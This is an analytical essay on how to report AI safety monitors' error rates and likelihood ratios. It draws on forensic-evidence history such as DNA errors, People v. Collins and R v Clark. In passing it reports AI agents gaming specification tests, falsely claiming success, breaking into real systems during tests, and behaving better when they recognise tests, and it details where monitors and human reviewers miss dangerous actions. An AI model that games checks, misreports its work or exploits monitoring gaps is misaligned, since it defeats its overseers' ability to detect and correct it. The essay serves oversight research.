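When Gemini gave only a verdict, it flagged bad test cases about 2.4 times as often as good ones. Half the test cases were bad, so about 70% of its flags were correct. If only 1 run in 10,000 were bad, the same ratio would make only about 0.02% of its flags correct. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* warns that precision on a benchmark reveals little about precision in use.

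These monitors would probably do better on ordinary work. Many of the harmless examples came from tasks designed to tempt a model to cheat, which could make an honest response look suspicious. Yang and colleagues also chose mostly inexpensive models, and newer ones now outperform them.

In the same study, training a small model to recognise insecure code cut its miss rate for that problem from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of only 3%. The same model missed 86% of specification gaming in coding tasks. A developer who converted its scores using examples of insecure code would get impressive ratios that did not apply to an agent that games its tests.

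### What developers report from deployed monitors

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a monitor checks risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast filter examines each risky action, and a slower check that reasons in writing reviews whatever the filter flags. The filter alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 11. With both stages, the system blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones, which raises the ratio to about 200. The miss rates are rough because Anthropic had only 52 real examples of dangerous actions.

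In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) is not permission to overwrite the project's history.

Results were very different in a test built around such ambiguity, described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The test covered 253 actions from tasks such as deleting old branches or cancelling jobs, and the testers varied how precisely the user had specified the target. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that the testers judged dangerous and blocked 20% of the others, so a block was no more likely for a dangerous action than for a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Some of the misses were actions that auto mode allows without consulting the monitor, but the ratio was also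 about 1 for the actions that the monitor did check. An AI model helped to label the actions, and other judges might disagree with its labels in ambiguous cases. Even so, the gap between ratios of 200 and 1 is a strong reason to print a ratio only on alerts from the kind of work it was measured on.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a monitor that checked its employees' use of Claude Code and raised about 10,000 alerts a week, close to the number in the million-run example. Another model removed common false alarms, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher then reviewed the summaries but read only about 20 full transcripts a week. The monitor had caught 91% of 187 staged attacks, but that test did not include the model that removes false alarms. If that model kept only half of the attacks the monitor flagged, the two together would catch about 46%.

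A monitor also cannot flag a run it never examines. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's next report, Anthropic's monitors covered some kinds of internal traffic completely but only 0.2% of another kind, where all the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of the risk had occurred. A monitor with 90% sensitivity that examines 0.2% of runs catches 0.18% of the bad ones, so overseers need to see a monitor's coverage beside its sensitivity.

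Serious cases can be far rarer than 1 in 10,000. In September 2026, Anthropic described a search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. A Claude model reviewed the flagged transcripts, which were too many for any team of people to read. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

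### What frequent false alarms do to reviewers

People who receive many false alarms tend to stop responding to them, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each risky command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approvals do not prove that users had stopped reading the requests.

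An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

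Anthropic sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own code. The article gives no false alarm rate for auto mode in this experiment, and a monitor can catch 89% of dangerous commands by blocking nearly everything. Still, the testers' low refusal rate supports what Anthropic had written in February, that employees paid little attention to such requests because so few turned up anything malicious.

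Tired reviewers can also dismiss correct alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that staff rejected some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

One possible remedy is a *likelihood alarm*, which has several levels to show how probable a real problem is, instead of only sounding or staying silent. The bands in the example would work this way. An overseer who found a real problem in about every third or fourth top-band alert would have good reason to keep reading them. If all 10,089 alerts were simply marked "flagged", the overseer would open more than a hundred for each real case. The experiment with the testers cannot show whether grading would have helped, because it did not vary how requests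 displayed their risk. Grading could backfire if overseers stopped reading the lower band, which contains more than half of the bad runs that the monitor flags.

### Setting a threshold for a reviewer who gets tired

Lowering the alert threshold takes more of reviewers' time and can also tire them, making them less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines this second effect. Turan had a language model score 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and simulated a person who reviewed every action scoring above a threshold. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action they review until they reach a fixed capacity. After that, their chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%.

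A high threshold lets dangerous actions through without review, while a low one exhausts the reviewer. The best threshold lay in between:

| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
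| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that no real person took part and that this pattern follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulation shows that more review can make a system less safe, but not where the best threshold lies for a real team. The testers' falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment suggests that the assumption is reasonable. But even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, which suggests that the simulated reviewer is too good at the start.

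The result also depends on the order of review. The simulated reviewer sees actions as they arrive, so harmless ones can use up attention before a dangerous one appears. An overseer who checks finished runs can read the highest-scoring ones first. In Turan's model, adding low-scoring runs to the end of the list would then do no harm, because the overseer would be tired only when reading the least suspicious runs. The threshold matters most when an agent has to wait for approval of each action, because the overseer can't sort the actions by score.

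### Who should set the threshold, and by what costs

In practice, the alert threshold often depends on how much time reviewers have. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that the number of cases people can review fixes the acceptable false alarm rate, and developers then choose the threshold that produces it. A better ranking helps reviewers find more problems in the same amount of time. In Advani's study of agents that falsely report success, reviewers reading 10% of the runs would have found 72% of the false claims by following the statistical classifier's ranking, compared with 13% by following the best AI judge's.

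But staffing is a poor reason to accept a particular level of risk. Suppose each alert takes 15 minutes to read. In the million-run example, reading every alert in the top band takes 35 hours and turns up 40 bad runs, which is less than an hour per bad run. Reading the band from 80 to 94 takes almost 2,500 hours and turns up 50 bad runs, or about 50 hours per bad run. Reading that band is worthwhile if the harm prevented by finding a bad run outweighs 50 hours of a reviewer's time.

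The organisation that uses the agent can judge that harm better than the monitor's developer. Its managers should set the threshold before the alerts arrive, because a reviewer with a long queue has a reason to raise it. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" one considered 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Real reviewers, such as a company's engineers and its security staff, could easily differ as much.

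A miss may harm outsiders rather than the developer or the user. In the incidents Anthropic searched for, its models broke into other organisations' systems. A company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold so high that it fails to protect outsiders, so regulators and customers have reason to ask how it chose the threshold and what it leaves unread. With 100 hours of reading time, the reviewers in the example could read the whole top band and 260 alerts from the band below. They would leave 9,689 alerts unopened, with about 49 bad runs among them.

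## Stating error rates and claiming no more than the tests support

Every likelihood ratio on an alert depends on a false alarm rate, which someone has to measure. DNA analysts argued over error rates in the 1990s, when they told courts that a profile occurred in one person in a billion but said little about how often laboratories made mistakes.

### A rare profile and a fallible laboratory

At O. J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995, a prosecution witness gave at least 76 different frequencies for blood characteristics in one afternoon, ranging from 1 in 1 to 1 in 1 trillion. Koehler (1996), in *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, objected that such numbers describe a match, while the court has only a laboratory's report of a match. A laboratory may report a match because two people happen to share a profile or because someone mislabelled a tube.

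As explained earlier, the likelihood ratio of a reported match is roughly one divided by the sum of the random match probability and the chance of a false report. Once the profile is rare, the laboratory's mistakes determine almost everything:

| Random match probability | Chance of a false report | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
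| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |

Koehler and two colleagues estimated the rate of mistakes from proficiency tests, in which laboratories compare samples whose sources the test organizers know. In five sets of results from 1988 to 1994, the rate of false matches ranged from 1 in several hundred to 1 in several thousand. The likelihood ratio could therefore be no more than several hundred to several thousand, however rare the profile.

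Laboratories have since changed their methods, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones. But Koehler (2018), in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, still told judges that no studies put a competent examiner's chance of a false DNA match below one in a million. His own estimate, according to ASU News' *Koehler quoted on DNA fallibility in 'Los Angeles Times'*, was about 1 in 1,000. The same article describes a 2004 arrest in New Jersey for the decades-old murder of a schoolgirl. Two years later, investigators found that the laboratory had contaminated the evidence with the defendant's DNA, which it was testing for a different case.

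Jurors can misread an error rate the same way they can misread a match probability. If the other evidence gives odds of 1 to 1,000 that a suspect is the source, a reported match from a laboratory that errs once in 1,000 cases raises the probability to about 50%, not 99.9%.

Some DNA experts testified that false matches were impossible. Koehler explains that they counted only failures of the chemistry and left out contamination, mislabelling and misreading, which caused most of the errors in the tests. Others wrongly argued that nobody had documented an error in a real case; a laboratory in a San Diego rape case had switched the defendant's sample with the victim's. Even an absence of documented errors would have been weak evidence, because in real cases there is usually no independent way to find out the right answer.

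### Six false identifications in 3,638

In 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues published the largest early test of fingerprint examiners, in which 169 examiners were each given about 100 pairs of prints. Thompson reports that 4,083 of the comparisons involved usable prints from different people, and that examiners reached a conclusion in 3,638 of these. Six of the conclusions were false identifications, a rate of 0.17%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 0.33%, or 1 in 306, at the 95% confidence level.

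Even if examiners identified every pair of prints from the same finger, an identification would have a likelihood ratio of only about 600, or 300 at the upper bound of the false positive rate. This is why Thompson thinks the ratio for a fingerprint identification is closer to 1,000 than to 100,000.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised President Obama, accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid but subjective method, according to Forensic Resources' *PCAST Report*. Its 2016 report recommended that examiners disclose the error rates from studies of their method whenever they report a conclusion, so that courts would hear them. Without an estimate of accuracy, PCAST wrote, a claim that two samples are similar is "scientifically meaningless: it has no probative value".

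This is too strong if taken literally. An untested examiner may be very accurate, but the reader has no way to know. Lund and Iyer's juror, who knew only that examiners say "identified" more often when the identification is true, could still assign the word a ratio of 2. PCAST's demand is still sound as a rule for what to print in a report, and the council kept it when answering critics in an addendum, PCAST (2017).

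PCAST suggested telling jurors that false positives could be as common as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. The second study was weaker, and some of its errors may have been clerical. Without that explanation, a reader could easily give the two figures equal weight.

The error rate also depends on how researchers treat inconclusive answers. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) criticised a study in which 86 handwriting examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers. The examiners wrongly attributed 114 to the same writer, and the researchers reported an error rate of 3.1%. Leaving out the inconclusive answers raises it to 3.6%. Kukucka also wanted to count it as an error when examiners wrongly answered that samples were "probably" by the same writer. In their *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and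 colleagues (2022) answered that they had also published the rate without inconclusive answers, and that examiners say "probably" because they mean something weaker than a definite attribution.

For a likelihood ratio, the important thing is to treat unassessed runs the same way in both rates. Suppose a monitor flags 60 of 100 bad runs and cannot assess another 20, and flags 10 of 1,000 harmless runs and cannot assess another 200. Counting every run gives a ratio of 0.60 / 0.01, or 60. Counting only the runs it could assess gives 0.75 / 0.0125, also 60. A developer who leaves the unassessed runs out of the rate for bad runs but not the rate for harmless runs gets 75.

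### An average rate and a particular examiner

Some experts rejected error rates altogether. Bruce Weir, a prosecution expert in the Simpson trial, said he did not think they were relevant to casework. In 1996 the US National Research Council advised against combining error rates with match probabilities, because nobody could reliably determine the chance of error in a particular case. An average error rate includes mistakes by careless laboratories, so it may be too high for a laboratory that checked its work twice.

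Koehler compares this to predicting that a newly married couple will stay together because they love each other. Any case has some favourable details, and not every laboratory can be better than average. A laboratory that claims to be better should prove it with test results, but few have done enough tests. Ten comparisons without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, and a hundred without an error are compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

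There is some support for the objection that an average error rate may not describe a particular examiner. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) had 173 volunteer examiners make 8,640 comparisons. The false positive rate was about 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases, but a limited number of examiners made most of the errors. The average was therefore probably too high for most examiners and much too low for a few. A court seldom knows which kind of examiner is testifying. Until that examiner has a long record, the average is a far better estimate of their error rate than zero.

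AI developers are better placed to answer this objection. They can run one monitor on thousands of cases overnight, so an overseer doesn't have to rely on an average across different monitors. That monitor's error rate can still vary between kinds of task, just as error rates vary between examiners.

### Two programs and one DNA sample

Software can calculate a likelihood ratio to several digits without settling how strong the evidence is. When a sample contains several people's DNA, parts of one person's profile may be missing and stray fragments may appear, so analysts use programs to weigh the possible combinations. Sallavaci explains that the analyst chooses which hypotheses to compare and how many contributors to assume, and the program then does hundreds of thousands of calculations that nobody could do by hand.

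In one US federal case, two such programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, analysed the same DNA evidence. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the defendant *not* having contributed, while TrueAllele gave a ratio of between 1.2 million and 16.7 million in the opposite direction, depending on the reference population. William Thompson, who examined the case in 2023, traced the difference to the programs' modelling assumptions, their thresholds for treating a faint signal as DNA, and their estimates of how much each person had contributed.

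The two results differ by a factor of at least 29 million, so they cannot both be a good guide to the strength of the evidence. Yet an expert could have truthfully told the court that both programs had passed validation studies. The court needed to know how each program had performed on similar mixtures with as little DNA.

People who estimate the inputs themselves have the same problem. Morrison and colleagues describe handwriting examiners whose estimates were off by an average of 20 percentage points. Such errors multiply when an examiner combines several features. An examiner who thinks three independent features each occur in 5% of people's writing, when each occurs in 25%, will report a ratio of 8,000 instead of 64.

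A developer can check for this kind of disagreement by running a second, differently built monitor on the most serious alerts. If one monitor's result supports a ratio of 1,000 and the other's supports a ratio of 2, the report should give both ratios, and someone should read the log before acting on either.

### Printing the test results themselves

Lund and Iyer object to asking whether a method "has been validated", as if the answer could only be yes or no. The word "validated" leaves out how many tests there were, under what conditions and with what results. They imagine two experts who make the same statement in court. One has done many realistic tests without an error, and the other has done only a few and made several errors. A reader should give the first expert's opinion more weight, but can do so only if the report includes the test results.

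Some evidence suggests that readers can use such figures. Thompson describes research in which students' judgments of a DNA match reflected how likely a false match was. Members of a jury pool did not always believe the expert's estimate of laboratory error, but they weighed the match according to their own estimates.

Readers had more trouble when they had to combine two rates. The jury pool members mentioned earlier, who gave DNA evidence too much weight, had seen a 1 in 1 trillion chance of a coincidental match alongside a 1 in 100 chance of contamination, and the first number may have distracted them from the second. In another experiment, students saw statistics showing that a match between the lead in two bullets was worthless as evidence, but they recognised this only after discussing the case in a group.

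An overseer may have nobody to discuss an alert with, so a report should give one overall false alarm rate that includes every source of error, followed by the counts behind it. The full data can go in a file for specialists. The researchers behind a 2022 follow-up fingerprint study with 156 examiners published the data on participants' answers, as To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*.

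### What 3,000 clean tests can support

Suppose a developer runs a monitor on 3,000 harmless cases and it raises no false alarms. The developer can't report a false alarm rate of zero, which would make the likelihood ratio infinite. If the true rate is r, the chance of getting through n cases without a false alarm is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is

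r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 3,000 cases this is 0.1%. The data therefore support a likelihood ratio of at most about 1,000, even if the monitor flags every bad run. If it flags 80% of them, the limit is 800.

| Harmless cases without a false alarm | Highest plausible false alarm rate | Highest ratio the tests support |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4 |
| 100 | 3% | 34 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
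| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

One false alarm among the 3,000 harmless cases would have lowered the limit to about 630. A developer who wants to report a ratio of 1 million needs to test the monitor on about 3 million harmless cases, however confident they are in its design.

The limit is deliberately cautious. If someone began by considering every false alarm rate equally plausible, then after 3,000 cases without a false alarm they would put the chance of one in the next case at about 1 in 3,000, which would justify a ratio of 3,000. Printing "0 false alarms in 3,000 cases" beside the ratio lets readers with a different view of the monitor calculate their own.

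The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the developer ran 30 tasks 100 times each, and the monitor tends to give the same result on every run of a task, the test provides little more evidence than 30 independent cases would. The false alarm rate could then be almost 10%, and the highest ratio the test could support would be about 10.

The strength of a clean result is limited by how many known bad cases the monitor was tested on, and developers usually have far fewer of these than harmless cases. A monitor that catches all 40 staged attacks could still miss 7% of similar attacks. When it finds nothing, overseers can therefore divide the odds of an attack by at most about 14, even though an alert from the same monitor might let them multiply the odds by 1,000.

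### The claim that the tests were about

A test supports a ratio only for the claim it tested. Koehler (1993), in *Error and Exaggeration in the Presentation of DNA Evidence at Trial*, distinguishes whether the laboratory's reported match is real, whether the trace came from the suspect, and whether the suspect committed the crime. The evidence is weaker for each successive claim because each allows more innocent explanations.

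Simpson's lawyers suggested that the police had planted his blood at the scene. Koehler later pointed out that a juror who thought there was a 20% chance of this could not give the match a likelihood ratio above 5 as evidence that Simpson had been there, even if the ratio for the blood being his was enormous.

Reports from monitors also need this care. Suppose tests show that a monitor almost never reports an edit to a test file when the agent made none. The likelihood ratio for "the agent edited the file" might then be 1,000. But if 1 in 5 honest runs includes such an edit for ordinary reasons, the ratio for "the agent was cheating" cannot exceed 5. A report that prints the 1,000 under the heading "Cheating detected" overstates the evidence, because the tests only measured how well the monitor detects edits.

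### When the tests are unlike the real work

The 95% bound allows for bad luck in drawing the test cases, but not for the possibility that those cases don't represent real use. CSAFE (2025) summarises a fingerprint test in which examiners made no false identifications, but missed the match for 41% of the prints even though the right finger was in the database. More than 92% of the prints were clear enough to search for, and CSAFE called for future tests to include a wider range of images, closer to those in real casework. Similarly, a monitor tested on short bug fixes may behave quite differently on a week-long database migration.

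People also behave differently when they know they are being tested, so Koehler considers tests more informative when they are blind, meaning that an outside body sends the laboratory samples disguised as ordinary work. The same problem can arise with AI models, and developers may find it harder to disguise the test.

The UK AI Security Institute (2026) investigated an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, better at recognising tests, or both, and an overseer cannot tell which from the lower attack rate.

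Suppose a model behaves well in all 3,000 tests but recognises 60% of them as tests and would have behaved well in those anyway. Only the other 1,200 are informative, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.1% to 0.25%. The developer may not know how many tests to exclude, because a model's statements about being tested are an imperfect guide to what it recognised.

False alarm rates suffer less from this problem, because developers can measure them on logs of ordinary work instead of staged tests. The most vulnerable figures are how often an agent misbehaves and how often a monitor catches it. A report can at least describe the tests:

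> The monitor raised no false alarms in 3,000 harmless runs, which supports a likelihood ratio of at most about 1,000. All of those runs were bug fixes. This run changed a customer database, and nobody has measured the monitor's false alarm rate for that kind of work.

The ratio roughly indicates what the monitor can do on familiar work, but an overseer who reads this should not multiply anything by 1,000. The last sentence is a reason to look at the log.

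### Evidence without a usable error rate

Some tools now translate a model's internal activity into text. Such a tool might report that an agent was "planning to hide the deletion" even though the agent's written reasoning didn't mention hiding anything. The report could alert an overseer to a real plan, or it could be a fabrication.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's monitors are already based on interpretability tools, which are used to study the internal workings of models. But the company's interpretability team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

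PCAST's rule would keep a finding out of a report until someone had measured how accurate such findings are. That makes sense in court, because jurors can't investigate for themselves. But an overseer who can investigate may benefit from an uncertain lead if it takes little effort to check. The report should open with what can be confirmed from the log, such as that the agent deleted 14 files without permission. It can then add that results from an experimental tool suggest the agent meant to hide this, that the tool's error rate for such findings is unknown, and which part of the log to read. It shouldn't attach a likelihood ratio to the lead.

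### A proposed rule for machine-generated evidence

American courts may soon have to decide how much testing to demand of AI systems themselves. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that have been reliably applied. A party could avoid these requirements by submitting a program's output without calling an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the same standard, with an exception for the output of simple scientific instruments.

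The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027, so federal judges do not yet have to apply it. It would also govern only what a court may admit, so a company could still rely on a monitor's score that a court would exclude when deciding whether to shut down an agent.

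## Combining findings without counting evidence twice

An error rate describes one test, but a court or an overseer often has several findings that bear on the same question. Multiplying the findings' likelihood ratios correctly combines them when they are independent. If one finding partly repeats another, multiplying counts the shared part twice and can make weak evidence look conclusive.

### When to multiply

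Suppose an overseer has two findings, E₁ and E₂, and wants to know whether a run is bad (H₁) or harmless (H₂). The likelihood ratio for both findings together is

[P(E₁ | H₁) / P(E₁ | H₂)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, H₁) / P(E₂ | E₁, H₂)].

The first fraction is the ordinary likelihood ratio of E₁. The second is the likelihood ratio of E₂ for someone who already knows E₁. It equals the ordinary ratio of E₂ if E₁ doesn't change the probability of E₂ among either the bad runs or the harmless runs. If E₂ just copies E₁, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so E₂ adds nothing.

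Two good monitors will often agree because both flag bad runs, and this agreement doesn't prevent us from multiplying their likelihood ratios. But multiplying counts evidence twice when the monitors raise false alarms on the same harmless runs.

DNA analysts can multiply the rates of the features in a profile because those features occur independently. Thompson notes that fingerprint features are probably not independent, which makes the rarity of a whole print much harder to estimate. The shoeprint examiner's calculation in *R v T* also depended on the features being independent.

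### A couple in a yellow car

The classic warning about multiplying probabilities is the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968). In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She saw a young blonde woman running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who roughly fitted the description, but Brooks could not identify Janet and the neighbour had been unsure about Malcolm at a line-up.

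The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain that the probability of several independent events all happening is the product of their separate probabilities. The instructor could not say how common yellow cars were, so the prosecutor supplied the figures himself:

| Characteristic | Prosecutor's figure |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
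| Woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |
| All six, multiplied | 1 in 12 million |

The jury convicted both defendants. Malcolm appealed, and the court reversed his conviction. It found no evidence for any of the six figures and no proof that the characteristics were independent. Most men with beards also have moustaches, for instance. If all of them did, the moustache would add no information once a witness had mentioned the beard, and the product would be 1 in 3 million.

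The prosecutor also committed the prosecutor's fallacy by treating 1 in 12 million as the chance that the Collinses were innocent, which would have been wrong even if all six figures had been accurate and independent. In an appendix, the court supposed that about 12 million couples could have been in the area. On average, one of them would fit the description. The chance that none fits is about 37%, the chance that exactly one fits is also about 37%, and the chance that two or more fit is about 26%. The witnesses had seen one such couple, which rules out the first possibility. The chance that at least one other couple fit the description is therefore 26 in 63, or just over 40%.

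That is the chance that a second such couple existed, not the chance that the Collinses were innocent. If all 12 million couples were equally likely suspects at the start, a likelihood ratio of 12 million brings the odds to about even. The other evidence would then have to decide the case. For example, Brooks had lost between $35 and $40, and Malcolm paid $35 in traffic fines the next day. He and Janet gave different explanations for where that money came from.

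### Two deaths in one family

In November 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. Christopher had died in 1996 at 11 weeks old and Harry in 1998 at 8 weeks. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that in a family like hers the chance of a cot death (the sudden death of a baby from unexplained natural causes) was 1 in 8,543. He squared this to get a chance of 1 in 73 million for two such deaths.

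Squaring is correct only if one cot death in a family makes a second no more likely. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that unknown genetic or environmental factors could easily put some families at higher risk, so the figure was probably far too extreme. If the chance of a second cot death after a first were 1 in 100, which is close to later estimates, two would occur in about 1 in 850,000 such families, 85 times as often as Meadow's figure implies.

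Some newspapers then committed the prosecutor's fallacy by reporting 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental. The Society pointed out that two murders in one family are also very unlikely, and that the jury had to compare the two explanations. The fallacy leaves out this comparison, whereas falsely assuming independence can reverse its result. Researchers have disagreed about the real rates, but an invented example shows the reversal. Suppose a parent murders two babies in 1 in 5 million such families. With Meadow's figure, murder looks about 15 times as likely as two cot deaths. With 1 in 850,000 instead, two cot deaths are about six times as likely as murder.

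The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in *R v Clark* (2003) mainly because the pathologist, Alan Williams, had not disclosed tests that found bacteria in Harry's spinal fluid, which suggested a possible natural cause of death. The judges added that the statistics would probably have been a sufficient ground on their own if the lawyers had argued the point fully. They also noted that the health service had given the Clarks special support after Christopher died. That programme would have addressed almost no risk if the chance of two cot deaths were really 1 in 73 million.

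### When one finding shapes another

Clark's case also involved a less obvious kind of double counting. Williams first attributed Christopher's death to a chest infection. After concluding that someone had shaken Harry, he reviewed Christopher's case and decided that the evidence suggested smothering. The prosecution then argued that signs of injury in both babies were too much of a coincidence. Williams had good reason to look again, but his new opinion about Christopher was not independent of his opinion about Harry. When the evidence about Harry weakened, the court found that neither conviction could stand.

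The earlier example of the suspect who admitted touching a glass involved the same problem, and the error can be large. Suppose a fingerprint comparison alone has a likelihood ratio of 50 and a confession has a ratio of 20, for a combined ratio of 1,000. An examiner who lets the confession influence the comparison might report 1,000 for the fingerprint, and the court would then multiply by 20 again to get 20,000. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, the court would arrive at a probability of 95% instead of the correct 50%.

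In December 2015 the National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the US Department of Justice, adopted *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*. Under this rule, examiners should rely only on information they need to draw a conclusion from the physical evidence with an accepted method. The rule excludes a suspect's incriminating statements and criminal record, and the results of other forensic tests, however much they matter to the verdict.

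One commenter wanted to restrict the rule to examiners who link a trace to a particular source. The commission's subcommittee refused, citing a 2014 experiment by Itiel Dror and colleagues on a simpler task, in which experts judged the sex of the same skeleton. Of those given no other information, 31% judged it to be male, compared with 72% of those told that DNA showed a man and none of those told that it showed a woman. The effect was very large, but the experiment used one skeleton and small groups, so it cannot show how often context changes conclusions in casework.

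Others objected that examiners cannot work without context. A laboratory scientist asked whether she could still talk to a detective about which items to test first. The subcommittee agreed that information needed to choose the right tests is relevant, at least at the start. It suggested that a case manager could know the whole case and pass on only what each examiner needs. Laboratory directors doubted that small laboratories could spare anyone for this, and the subcommittee replied that case managers were only one option.

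The Court of Appeal went further in defending context, firmly rejecting the suggestion that pathologists should not hear accounts of a death before they begin, because a post-mortem alters the body and can destroy evidence needed to test a suspect's explanation. But it expected pathologists to write down what they had been told. These objections show that the relevant information differs from task to task. They give a fingerprint examiner no reason to hear about a confession, which cannot make the ridges on a print clearer.

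### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers often have one language model check another, or ask several models the same question and accept the majority answer. Both practices work best when the models make different mistakes, but several studies have found that models often make the same ones.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. On another set, answered by 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% from guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different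 companies.

The overlap can also make models less reliable at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may miss the faults they share.

Taking a majority vote among models does not prevent double counting, because models can share the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. Weak models also lower a vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

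Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

Meyer and colleagues found that repeated answers from a single model can also share a mistake. Ten matching answers may therefore amount to one piece of evidence.

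### Two alerts with a ratio of 90

The earlier monitor flags 90% of bad runs and 1% of harmless ones, so each alert has a likelihood ratio of 90. If 1 run in 10,000 is bad, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, and one alert raises the chance that a run is bad to 0.9%. If a second monitor with the same error rates flags the same run, and the two are independent, the combined ratio is 90 × 90 = 8,100 and the chance rises to 45%. If the second monitor only repeats the first, the chance stays at 0.9%.

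Most pairs of monitors will fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models make the same error. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between the errors, both err with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two monitors that each raise false alarms on 1% of harmless runs, this comes to 0.0001 + 0.0099ρ. The first term is so small that even a slight correlation swamps it. The table applies the formula to a million runs, 100 of them bad, and assumes the same correlation among bad runs and harmless ones:

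| Correlation | Bad runs that both flag | Harmless runs that both flag | Chance that a run flagged by both is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 81 | 199 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 82 | 1,090 | 7% |
| 0.26 | 83 | 2,674 | 3.0% |
| 0.36 | 84 | 3,664 | 2.2% |
| 1 (one repeats the other) | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

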